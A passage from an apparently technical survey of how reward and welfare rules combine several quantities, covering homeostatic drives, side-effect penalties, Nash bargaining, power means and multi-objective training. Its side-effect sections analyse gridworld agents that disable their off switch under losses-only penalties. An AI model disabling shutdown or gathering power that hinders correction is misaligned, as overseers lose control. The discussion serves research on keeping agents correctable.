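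$$D(h) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

When $m = n$, drive is an $L_p$ norm of the gap between the state and the set points. The animal's reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces its drive:

$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

Suppose the set points are 10 for food and 10 for water, with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. An animal with 7 units of food and 10 of water has a drive of $\sqrt{3^4} = 9$. If it eats 2 units, the gap and the drive both fall to 1, so the reward is 8. The table gives the reward for meals of different sizes, first for this animal and then for one that is also 3 units short of water. Bold marks the best meal in each case.

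| Meal | Food afterwards | Reward, water at 10 | Reward, water at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 10 | **9** | **3.73** |
| 6 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 15 | −16 | −13.84 |

A meal of 6 gives no reward, because it leaves the animal as far above the set point as it was below it before. A meal of 8 is worse than not eating. Thirst more than halves the reward for a good meal, which fits experiments where one unmet need suppresses appetite for other things.

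Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$ so that food is worth more to a hungrier animal. When water is at its target level, the first unit of food is worth 5, the second 3, the third 1 and the fourth −1. If $m$ and $n$ were equal, each of the first three units would be worth 1.

An agent rewarded for reducing its distance from a set point gains nothing by moving away to collect the reward for coming back. Going from 7 units of food to 15 and then to the set point of 10 earns −16 and then 25. The total is 9, the same as for going straight to 10. Without discounting, only the first and last states affect the total, so the agent has no reason to avoid a dangerous detour. If a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much, the detour earns only 6.5, while the direct route still earns 9. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, for an agent that discounts the future, maximising reward and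 minimising total discounted deviation lead to the same behaviour.

Another simulation used agents that began with no knowledge of which actions were good. Each agent started 30 units from its set point and could move up or down one unit at a time. One agent never strayed more than 40 units from the set point in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units, and the average state converged on the set point.

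These results depend on accurately estimating how an action will change the internal state. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that, before digestion has any effect, animals use taste and smell to estimate how much a food will reduce their hunger. On this account, saccharin attracts animals because its taste makes them overestimate that reduction. An artificial agent with a poor sensor could make the same mistake, even with a correct drive function.

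Later work on artificial agents, such as *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), still defines reward as the reduction of deviations from set points. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that one planning method can solve both Keramati and Gutkin's problem and a one-sided version that minimises only positive drive. A designer who uses that method can therefore choose between the two forms based on how the quantity behaves.

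### Language models on homeostatic tasks

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas argues that AI systems should have target levels for their objectives. He observes that for most biological needs, an excess harms the objective the agent was maximising. He proposes penalising the agent by a weighted sum of squared deviations from the targets. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips would then stop at about 100, whereas a maximiser would keep making them indefinitely. Pihlakas accepts that some objectives, such as accumulating money, have no upper target, and for these he recommends diminishing returns.

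*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) builds these distinctions into a set of small simulated worlds. Food has separate penalties for deficiency and excess, and neither applies between a lower and an upper threshold, because small variations there do no harm. Injury has only a penalty, and gold coins only a positive score.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could keep to set points over a long task. It used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. At each step, the model chose how much of a resource to consume, and random changes also moved the level up or down. The model then received the new level and a reward that fell if the level was too far from its target in either direction. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt.

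Both models largely succeeded at regulating one quantity, but with two independent quantities they often consumed far too much of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini was 301 units above the second target at step 30. It consumed 15 units at the next step, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, to 325 at step 99. It finished 10,978 units above the second target and 3 units above the first. In another run, the model regulated both quantities correctly for about 40 steps, then began to overconsume the second and finished 227 units above target.

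Recovery was slow because a model couldn't consume a negative amount. After overshooting, it could only stop and wait for random changes to lower the level. But this doesn't explain why a model that was 300 units over would consume more. The reward doesn't explain it either, because it correctly penalized excess. The experiment is therefore evidence that these models failed to follow a two-sided goal, but it gives no evidence that the scoring rule encouraged the failure.

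Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes. The models may have copied their own recent actions, or they may have fallen back on maximisation because developers train them on summed rewards. The experiment did not test these explanations. Results from a related task suggest that the problem is not limited to set points. Both models had to collect two resources with diminishing returns, and they often pursued one and ignored the other. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put its whole allowance into the first resource from step 11 on and ended with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the second. A hint to balance the two helped considerably but did not prevent every failure.

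*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* presents examples rather than a failure rate, and some runs stayed on target to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averaging over many runs hides the pattern, because the failures begin at different steps and an excess of the first resource in one run can offset an excess of the second in another. Far stronger models have since replaced the two they tested, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would fail.

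### Penalties on side effects

Some designers also penalize change in both directions when they don't know which changes are harmful. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may break a vase in its path, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. Listing every object the agent should leave alone is impractical, so researchers have tried to write a general penalty for *side effects*, changes that the task did not require.

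Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide the design of such a penalty into two choices. The designer chooses a *baseline*, the situation with which to compare the agent's results, and a measure of how far the results deviate from it. Two of the best-known measures have the same general form:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_i w_i\, f\big(V_i(\text{baseline}) - V_i(\text{current})\big)$$

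The *relative reachability* measure takes $V_i$ to be how easily the agent can reach state $i$ of the world. It uses $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$, which counts losses and ignores gains. An agent that breaks a vase is penalized because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Breaking more vases puts more states out of reach and increases the penalty. An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred.

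*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *attainable utility preservation*. The designer supplies several extra reward functions, and $V_i$ is the most reward the agent could collect by pursuing function $i$. Here $f(d) = |d|$, so the penalty grows whether the agent becomes more or less able to pursue a goal. The designer divides the penalty by a scale, such as the total the agent could attain after doing nothing, multiplies it by a weight $\lambda$, and subtracts the result from the task reward.

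The extra functions don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, normally 30 at a time, and found that five were enough. Their explanation is that abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together, since broken equipment hinders many projects at once.

The next table shows both penalties for an agent with three extra goals, before any weighting or scaling. In the last row, doing nothing leads to shutdown, after which the agent can attain nothing.

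| Action | Attainable after doing nothing | Attainable after acting | Losses only | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break a vase | (5, 5, 5) | (5, 2, 5) | 3 | 3 |
| Build a useful tool | (5, 5, 5) | (7, 7, 7) | 0 | 6 |
| Disable the off switch | (0, 0, 0) | (5, 5, 5) | 0 | 15 |

Turner and colleagues use the absolute value mainly because of the off switch. They acknowledge that penalizing gains looks odd, because nobody minds if the agent gets better at the right task, but the designers must also remain able to correct the agent. If only losses were penalized, an agent could escape shutdown without penalty, since it would keep abilities it would otherwise have lost. Penalizing only gains would discourage this, but the agent could then break vases or shut itself down without penalty.

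### What happened when researchers swapped the two forms

Both groups ran *ablations*, experiments that change one part of a method and keep the rest the same. They used gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, each designed to encourage one particular side effect.

| Side effect to avoid | Reachability, losses only | Reachability, absolute | Attainable utility, losses only | Attainable utility, absolute |
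|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box into a corner | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Bumping into a person | not tested | not tested | Pass | Pass |
| Stopping an object on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Disabling the off switch | **Fail** | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |

The reachability columns come from Krakovna and colleagues. For these columns, they compared the agent's results with a world in which it had never acted, and ignored how many steps it took to reach a state. The attainable utility columns come from Turner and colleagues, who compared each action with doing nothing at that step.

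Both groups found that the losses-only form fails on the off switch, for the reason given in the worked example. Krakovna and colleagues add that this finding depends on how shutdown works. The failure did not occur in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent got stuck and the episode continued.

In the vase test, a vase moves along a conveyor belt towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The absolute form penalizes that deviation at every later step, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. The losses-only form avoided this because moving a vase is reversible and makes no state unreachable. When Krakovna and colleagues also counted the time needed to reach each state, both forms of reachability failed. Comparing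 each action with doing nothing at that moment solved the problem for both forms, because the agent is then penalized for the rescue only once.

This step-by-step comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose an extra goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps to disable the switch. If it waits now, it could still disable the switch at the next step, so acting immediately appears to gain only 1 point. At the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the real gain is 250 points. The version of their agent that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch unless $\lambda$ was above 1, and with $\lambda$ that high it never reached the goal in an ordinary task. The version that passed all five tests used a perfect model of the world to look nine steps ahead.

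### The price of penalizing gains

The absolute form penalizes improvements. In the worked example, building the tool carries twice the penalty of breaking the vase. With Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67 and a scale of 15 (the total the agent could attain after doing nothing), building the tool reduces the agent's reward by 0.27. If the designer values the tool at 0.2, the agent won't build it, but an agent penalized only for losses would. Krakovna and colleagues name this as the drawback of the absolute form, which "can impede the agent's ability to create desirable change" more than a penalty on decreases does.

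Counting deviation in either direction helps because the penalty measures what the agent could achieve across many unrelated goals. That is a reasonable definition of the agent's power, and it tracks human welfare only indirectly. A large gain in power is a warning sign even when it serves the task, because a more powerful agent is harder to correct. This benefit outweighed the drawback in the off-switch test, but a designer might decide otherwise for a job that is mainly building or repairing things.

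*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the absolute form and defends it as a way to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. It extends the method to other kinds of score and adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This helps a designer who doesn't know how strong to make the penalty, but the penalty is still as large for gains as for losses of the same size.

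### Is more bad as well as less?

A designer can make a rule ignore sign when both too much and too little of a quantity are bad, as with body temperature. Better health is not bad for a patient, so a penalty on any change in health would discourage a cure as much as an injury. Pihlakas makes the same distinction in his simulated worlds, which penalize both too much and too little food but do not penalize injury or gold in both directions.

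The agent's own power is a less obvious case. More power for the agent is bad for the people who may need to stop it, and their judgement should decide whether the increase counts as bad, even though it doesn't harm the agent's ability to do its task the way overeating harms nutrition. If the designer could measure those people's abilities separately, a penalty only on losses would be better for those abilities, since there is no reason to discourage an agent from making its overseers more capable.

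The excess must also be harmful in itself. If collecting more food leaves an agent less time to find water, the score should record that harm in the water channel. A penalty on extra food would count the harm twice and would still apply when water was plentiful.

Even for a quantity that passes the test, a misplaced set point causes the same sign reversal as in goal programming. Suppose a person needs 10 units of food and the designer enters 7 as the set point. Under the drive function from the first example, an agent earns a reward of 9 for reducing the person's food from 10 units to 7, which leaves them hungry.

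Deviations in the two directions may also differ in how much harm they do. A symmetric drive function scores body temperatures of 29°C and 45°C the same, since each is 8 degrees from normal. People have recovered from 29°C, but Keramati and Gutkin treat temperatures above 45°C as a point of no return. Separate penalties for deficiency and excess, as in Pihlakas's simulated worlds, let a designer give the more dangerous direction more weight.

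## Products and power means in bargaining and fair division

A norm discards the sign of each channel. A product keeps the signs but multiplies them, so the other channels decide whether an improvement in one channel raises or lowers the score. For $P = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n$, the derivative with respect to one channel is the product of the rest:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} x_j$$

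The product of the other channels is negative when an odd number of them are negative and none is zero. The table shows the effect with three channels.

| Values | Product | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 4) | 24 | 12, 8, 6 |
| (2, 3, −4) | −24 | −12, −8, 6 |
| (2, −3, −4) | 24 | 12, −8, −6 |
| (−2, −3, −4) | −24 | 12, 8, 6 |

Harming two of the three channels scores 24, as much as helping all three. When all three are negative, every derivative is positive, so an agent that improves its score in small steps first raises all three. Once one channel rises above zero, the derivatives with respect to the other two turn negative, and the agent lowers them again.

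With an even number of channels, an outcome that harms every channel has a positive score. Every derivative is also negative, as at (−6, −8), so further harm to any channel raises the score. A designer who checks that harming all three channels scores badly could therefore miss that harming all four scores well once someone adds a fourth. When one channel is exactly zero, changes to the others don't affect the score, so (0, 5, 5) and (0, 5, −500) both score 0.

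### Bargaining over gains

Economists have long used products without this problem, because they restrict the outcomes to which the product applies. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for people who can either reach an agreement or walk away. If they walk away, person $i$ gets $d_i$, and the vector of these values is the *disagreement point*. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises

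$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - d_i) \quad \text{subject to } u_i \ge d_i \text{ for everyone,}$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility from the agreement. Suppose that two people get (5, 5) if they walk away, and that three agreements are possible.

| Agreement | Utilities | Gains over (5, 5) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 7) | (1, 2) | 2 |
| B | (12, 4) | (7, −1) | −7 |
| C | (1, 2) | (−4, −3) | **12** |

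Without the constraint, the rule picks C, although both people would do better by walking away. The constraint removes B and C and leaves A. All the utilities in the table are positive, so checking for negative values would not have revealed the problem, which arises when the designer subtracts the disagreement point.

When no one's gain is allowed to be negative, raising one person's gain while the others' stay the same never lowers the product. Some outcome always satisfies this constraint, because everyone's gain is zero if they walk away.

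The product also has an advantage over the sum and the minimum: its ranking stays the same if one person's utilities are all multiplied by 1,000, because every product grows by the same factor. *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (Eckart, Psomas and Verma, 2024) gives an example with ten identical goods, each worth 1 to one person and a billion to another. Maximizing the sum gives all ten to the second person, maximizing the minimum gives nine to the first, and maximizing the product gives them five each.

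A weaker safeguard fails when items can be good for some people and bad for others. For indivisible goods, a common method finds the largest group of people who can all have positive utility at once, then maximises the product of their utilities, without requiring that those utilities be positive in the allocation it selects. *Greedy Algorithms for Fair Division of Mixed Manna* (Aleksandrov and Walsh, 2019) gives an example with two people and three items. The first person values the items at 2, −4 and 1, and the second at −4, 2 and 1. Both can have positive utility, so both are in the group. But the product is highest, at 12, when each receives the item they dislike and the first person also receives the third item, which gives utilities of −3 and −4. If they swapped the disliked items, their utilities would be 3 and 2, but the product would be only 6.

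### Dividing chores

No division of housework or unpopular shifts satisfies Nash's constraint, because the work has to be done and everyone would prefer to do none of it. Researchers therefore measure each person's burden as a positive number, called a *disutility*, and look for a way to use the product of these numbers.

*Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two people and three chores that can be split. Doing all of chore a gives the first person a disutility of 1 and the second person a disutility of 2. The disutilities are 3 and 1 for chore b, and 1 for each person for chore c.

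| Division | Burdens | Product |
|---|---|---|
| The second person does everything | (0, 4) | 0 |
| The first does a, the second does b, and they split c | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 |
| The first does b, the second does a and c | (3, 3) | 9 |

Maximising the product selects the last division, which is twice as burdensome for both people as the one above it. Minimising the product gives all the work to one person, because the other person's burden of zero makes the product zero however much the first person suffers.

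Maximising the product of burdens rewards extra burden, which is a sign reversal. Minimising it never rewards extra burden but favours unequal shares. Aleksandrov and Walsh show this with four identical chores divided between two people, who must each do at least one. A split of three and one has a product of 3, while an even split has a product of 4, so minimising the product selects the uneven split. Maximising the product of gains favours both larger and more equal gains, but neither maximising nor minimising the product of burdens favours both smaller and more equal burdens.

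Bogomolnaia and colleagues use *competitive division*. When goods are divided, everyone receives the same budget of pretend money, and prices adjust until the bundles people choose add up to exactly what is available. When chores are divided, each chore carries a payment, and everyone must earn the same amount in the way they find least burdensome. Nobody envies anyone else's bundle, because everyone chose from the same options. The division is also Pareto optimal.

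They proved that, for a broad class of preferences, how the product identifies the competitive divisions depends on whether everyone can gain. If c is a good worth 4 to each person, both can gain overall, and the competitive division gives them (1, 1), which maximises the product of utilities over the divisions in which both gain. If c is worth 2, the best they can both do is (0, 0), and that is the competitive result. If c is a chore, everyone must lose, and the competitive divisions are the *critical points* of the product of burdens along the Pareto frontier, including its local peaks and dips.

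In the example with three chores, the critical points have burdens of (1, 2), (1.5, 1.5), (2, 1) and (2.5, 0.83), with products of 2, 2.25, 2 and 2.08. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest choosing the point with the largest product, here (1.5, 1.5), though they offer no specific ethical argument for it. This maximises the product of burdens, but only over Pareto optimal divisions, which exclude (3, 3). The product still rises with the burden, so the method is safe only if someone has already removed the dominated options. An agent that is still learning which outcomes are possible can't reliably remove them.

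The division with the largest product of burdens can be a poor choice even when it is on the frontier. In *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods*, Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2020) consider two people dividing two chores. The first person's burden is 1 for chore A and a large number $L$ for chore B, and the second person's burdens are the reverse. There are three competitive divisions, with burdens of (1, 1), (5.5, 0.55) and (0.55, 5.5) when $L = 10$. They argue for the first, in which each person does the chore they mind less. Its product is 1, while the other two each have a product of 3.03, so choosing the largest product leaves one person with ten times the other's burden.

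The number of competitive divisions of chores can also grow exponentially with the number of people and chores, and small changes in preferences can force the chosen division to change abruptly. For these reasons, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016), in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, recommend a different rule for chores. It measures each person's burden as a share of the burden they would bear by doing every chore, then finds the Pareto optimal division at which these shares are equal. In the example with $L = 10$, this rule gives (1, 1).

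### Two counterexamples from matching

Restricting the product to the Pareto frontier works less well when everyone must do the same amount of work. In *Matching Markets with Chores*, Garg, Tröbst and Vazirani (2024) study problems in which each person does exactly one unit of work, such as one shift, and may split it between chores. They give a counterexample for each direction.

The first counterexample minimises the product. One person minds the easy shift at 1 and the hard shift at $C$, and a colleague minds them at 0 and 1. If the first person does a share $t$ of the hard shift, the colleague does the rest of it and a share $t$ of the easy one. The product of their burdens is

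$$(Ct + 1 - t)(1 - t).$$

This reaches its minimum of 0 at $t = 1$, where the first person does the whole hard shift. With $C = 100$, that person bears a burden of 100 but would have borne 1 in the colleague's place.

The second counterexample maximises the product over Pareto optimal divisions. The first person now minds the shifts at 1 and 2, and the colleague still minds them at 0 and 1. Every division is Pareto optimal, because moving work from one person to the other always helps one and hurts the other. The product is

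$$(2t + 1 - t)(1 - t) = 1 - t^2,$$

which is largest at $t = 0$. The colleague does the whole hard shift at a cost of 1, although the easy shift would have cost them nothing. No finite factor describes how much worse off the colleague is than they would be in the other person's place.

Garg and colleagues also consider adding a constant to everyone's utilities to make them positive. They point out that this makes unfairness look small without reducing it. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, adding 100 makes every division appear envy-free to within 1%.

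### An impossibility result for chores

Eckart and colleagues proved that no other formula that uses only the list of burdens can succeed where the product fails. They define a *welfarist rule* for chores as one that picks the division that minimizes a function $\mathcal{C}$, which depends only on each person's burden and rises whenever all the burdens rise.

The proof uses two people, and an example with four chores shows how it works. The first person assigns a disutility of 1 to every chore. The second assigns 1 to one chore and 4 to each of the other three. Suppose a welfarist rule always chooses an envy-free division.

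- The second person must do at least two chores' worth of work, or the first would envy them. This costs the second person at least 1 + 4 = 5.
- The first person must do at least 1.625 chores' worth, or the second would envy them. This costs the first person at least 1.625.
- Giving the second person only the chore they mind least would produce burdens of (3, 1). The rule chose an envy-free division instead, so $\mathcal{C}(3, 1)$ is at least as high as the cost of that division.
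- Both burdens in the envy-free division are larger than those in (1, 3), so its cost is higher than $\mathcal{C}(1, 3)$. Therefore $\mathcal{C}(3, 1) > \mathcal{C}(1, 3)$.

If the two people swap preferences, the same argument gives $\mathcal{C}(1, 3) > \mathcal{C}(3, 1)$, a contradiction. With more chores, the proof also rules out any guarantee that envy stays within a fixed factor, however large.

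The theorem concerns fairness, and a rule can fail to guarantee fairness without rewarding harm. For example, minimising the sum of burdens correctly favours smaller burdens but can't guarantee an envy-free division of chores. Maximising the product of utilities does guarantee an envy-free division of goods if they can be split, but changing the sign can't extend this guarantee, the product's main attraction, to chores.

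### Power means

The product belongs to a family that also contains the average and the minimum. For non-negative values, the *power mean* with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p(x) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, $x_i^p$ approaches $1 + p \log x_i$, and the formula tends to the exponential of the average logarithm, which is the geometric mean. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, the smallest value dominates and the result approaches the minimum. For the values (4, 1), the means are:

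| $p$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −10 | −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M_p(4, 1)$ | 2.92 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.07 | 1 |

A lower $p$ gives more weight to whoever is worst off. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that for any $p$ below 1, moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the mean, as long as the better-off person stays ahead. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that the best policy can be highly sensitive to $p$, and they compute small sets of policies that include a near-optimal one for every $p$ up to 1.

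Below zero, most of the family breaks down. At $p = 1/2$ the formula needs the square root of each value, and a negative number has no real square root. At $p = 2$ it squares away the sign, as the Euclidean norm does. The harmonic mean fails in a less obvious way. The harmonic mean of (1, 1) is 1, but that of (−1, 0.9), which is worse in both channels, is

$$\frac{2}{\frac{1}{-1} + \frac{1}{0.9}} = 18.$$

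The next table keeps the second channel at 0.9 and improves the first.

| First channel | −1 | −0.95 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 18 | 34.2 | no value | −14.4 | 0.95 |

The derivative in channel $i$ is $M_{-1}^2 / (n x_i^2)$, which is positive wherever it exists. The rule is still not monotone, because the formula can divide by zero. With the second channel at 0.9, the two reciprocals cancel when the first reaches −0.9, and the score jumps. An agent that starts at (−1, 0.9) and changes only the first channel in small steps would keep raising its score as it approached −0.9 and have no reason to cross to the positive side. To find this fault, a designer has to compare whole outcomes on both sides of the jump, not just check the derivative.

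### Malfare for harms

In *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, Cousins (2021) defines a separate function for aggregating harms, called *malfare*. Machine learning systems usually minimise a loss, such as an error rate, but nearly all standard welfare functions require non-negative utilities. Malfare instead measures overall harm from non-negative losses, and the designer minimises it. Adapting the usual axioms of welfare economics to harms leads to power means with $p \ge 1$.

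The condition on $p$ explains why minimising a product of burdens went wrong. The table compares an uneven split of four identical chores with an even one. Bold marks the lower mean in each row.

| $p$ | Burdens (3, 1) | Burdens (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (geometric mean) | **1.73** | 2 |
| 1 (average) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.24 | **2** |

Minimising the geometric mean favours an uneven split of harm, and minimising a power mean favours an even split only when $p$ is above 1. At $p = 2$, malfare is the Euclidean norm divided by the square root of the number of people. A norm is safe here because every input is a harm and the designer minimises the result.

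Minimising malfare generally differs from converting losses into utilities and maximising welfare. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 0% on one group and 40% on another, and a second has an error rate of 25% on both. With $p = 2$, their malfare is 0.283 and 0.25, so the second is better. If the designer instead maximises the geometric mean of the accuracies, the scores are 0.775 and 0.75, so the first is better. Cousins adds that for losses with no upper limit, such as squared error, in general no conversion to non-negative gains preserves the best solution.

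Malfare is also easier to estimate from data. The geometric mean is very steep near zero. The geometric mean of 1 and 0 is 0, but that of 1 and 0.0001 is 0.01, so an error of 0.0001 in one input changes the mean by a hundred times as much. Malfare functions have no such steep regions, which lets Cousins prove general limits on how much data a learner needs.

Eckart and colleagues use power means to get a partial guarantee for chores. They divide each person's burden by the burden that person would bear if they did every chore, then minimise the power mean of these ratios for some $p \ge 1$. When the chores can be split, each person's burden is at most $n^{1/p}$ times an equal share, where $n$ is the number of people. With ten people and $p = 10$, that factor is 1.26. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because the rule uses each person's burden for doing every chore as well as the list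 of actual burdens.

When an outcome benefits some people and harms others, a designer can compute a welfare score for the gains and a malfare score for the harms, but must still decide how to weigh one against the other.

### Nash welfare in reinforcement learning

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have adopted Nash welfare to make agents treat several users fairly. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a robot taxi that can earn total rewards of (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) by serving two neighbourhoods. The product of the rewards is highest for (1, 1), but no weighted sum is.

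A product makes learning harder because the best action depends on what the agent has already collected. If the agent has collected nothing, adding (1, 1) gives a higher product than adding (10, 0). But if it has already collected (0, 10), adding (10, 0) brings the totals to (10, 10), with a product of 100, while adding (1, 1) gives a product of 11. Fan and colleagues designed a learning algorithm that tracks the totals so far, and in two simulated worlds it achieved higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum. They also proved that finding even a close approximation to the best policy is computationally intractable in general.

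Fan and colleagues list monotonicity as the most basic requirement of a welfare function, but their general definition of the problem allows rewards to be any real numbers. The product of the reward totals meets this requirement only while every total is positive. If one of two channels records costs and its total is always negative, the agent increases the product by lowering the other channel's total.

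Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1. They describe the range as a normalisation for ease of exposition, but normalising can change how a product ranks outcomes. Dividing a channel by a positive constant doesn't affect the ranking, but moving the zero point can, even when every value is positive. The product ranks (3, 4) above (1, 9), with 12 against 9. If we add 10 to every value, the ranking reverses, with 182 against 209.

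Work on *bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown expected rewards, states the condition more openly. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) says that objectives based on geometric and power means require non-negative expected rewards. It allows individual rewards to be negative, as when a treatment that helps on average has side effects for some patients. The geometric mean is computed only from the expected rewards, so harm to those patients affects it only through them.

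Averaging can also hide unfairness when no value is negative. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that gives two users rewards of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability and one that always gives them slightly less than (0.5, 0.5). Taking the geometric mean of the average rewards favours the first policy, although in each run one user gets nothing. Fan and colleagues therefore compute the geometric mean for each run and then average the results. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) proposes a similar change of order for bandits.

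*FairDICE* (2025), a method for learning from recorded data, computes Nash welfare as the sum of the logarithms of the channels' total rewards. For positive totals, this gives the same ranking as the product. A negative number has no real logarithm, so a program using this form will usually produce an error in cases where the plain product would return a high score.

### Power means for language models

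Researchers also use power means in training language models to promote fairness across objectives. *GTAlign* (2025) multiplies powers of two scores, one for the user's welfare and one for the model's, and reports 7.2% higher social welfare on average than the alternatives it tested, which included a weighted sum.

Xiong and Singh developed a more general framework, which combines the rewards for objectives such as harmlessness and helpfulness by a weighted power mean:

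$$r = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i r_i^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight of objective $i$, and the weights add up to 1. Xiong and Singh assume that every reward lies between 0 and an upper limit. Rewards can't be negative because their main experiments use $p = 0.5$, which means taking the square root of each reward. But rewards learned from human comparisons have no natural zero, so the comparisons don't determine which answers deserve a negative reward. In their theoretical analysis, Xiong and Singh set the level of each reward by fixing its average under a known baseline policy.

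In their algorithm, the developer chooses a level $c$, and the *target set* contains every non-negative reward vector whose power mean is at least $c$. Training minimises the distance from the model's expected rewards, less the KL penalty, to the nearest point of this set, rather than maximising the power mean directly. The distance is defined even when some rewards are negative. Improving a channel never increases the distance, because the nearest target point can move by the same amount in the same direction and stay in the set.

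With equal weights, the harmonic mean and $c = 1$, the distance is 0 for (1, 1), 1.85 for (−1, 0.9) and 2.81 for (−2, 0.9). These distances rank the vectors correctly, although the harmonic mean itself puts (−1, 0.9) far above (1, 1). Every vector inside the target set is at distance 0, so a developer who sets $c$ too low gives the model no reason to improve once it reaches that set.

Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They also maximised the power mean directly, replacing negative rewards with 0 so that the formula would work. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, their method ended 0.015 from the target set and the direct method ended 1.314 away. Two methods based on weighted sums ended 0.078 and 0.103 away. The direct method did worse than both weighted-sum methods for four of the five choices of weights.

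They suggest that replacing negative rewards with 0 removed the training signal, since a model whose answers score −3 on harmlessness gets no extra reward for raising them to −1. The comparison favours their method, which was designed to minimise the distance they measured. That advantage doesn't explain why the direct method usually did worse than weighted sums, since neither was designed to minimise that distance.

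The framework also covers groups of users who want different balances between the objectives. Each group has its own target set, and one version of the algorithm minimises the malfare (with an exponent of at least 1) of the squared distances to these sets. Squared distances are never negative, so they meet the condition for malfare even when some rewards are negative.

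## Multiplied rewards and discounted penalties

Designers also multiply terms within a single reward, usually so that the agent does well on all of them at once. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm on its back to cross lunar terrain and bring its gripper to a target position and angle. The reward multiplies a score for the gripper's position by a score for its angle, each between 0 and 1. A gripper in exactly the right place but badly turned might score 1 for position and 0.1 for angle. The average of those scores is 0.55, which looks like moderate success, but their product is 0.1.

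A product of positive scores can rise when one score improves and the other gets worse. For example, going from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.4) raises the product from 0.25 to 0.36. Gains and losses offset each other in proportion, so doubling one score makes up for halving the other. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that improving one score while degrading the other does not raise the product.

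A third factor depends on how near the robot's body is to the target. It equals 1 within 30 centimetres and falls to 0.14 at 1.3 metres. When the target is out of reach, moving the arm does little to improve the arm's scores, so the robot gains most by walking. Once the body is within 30 centimetres, only the arm's accuracy can raise the reward. The robot therefore walks to the target and then reaches for it, without a programmed switch.

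This works because every factor lies between 0 and 1. The trouble starts when such a factor multiplies a negative number.

### A safety factor that shrinks the penalty

The robot also has to respect safety limits, such as a maximum walking speed and maximum joint torques. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues enforce these with an existing method called Constraints as Terminations. At each step, the method computes a number $d$ between 0 and 1 that rises with the size of the worst violation. It then multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by $1 - d$, as if the episode had ended with probability $d$.

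Robot designers usually discourage things like wasted power by subtracting a penalty. If $g$ is the gain from the task and $p$ is the penalty, the robot receives

$$(1-d)(g-p) = (1-d)\,g - (1-d)\,p.$$

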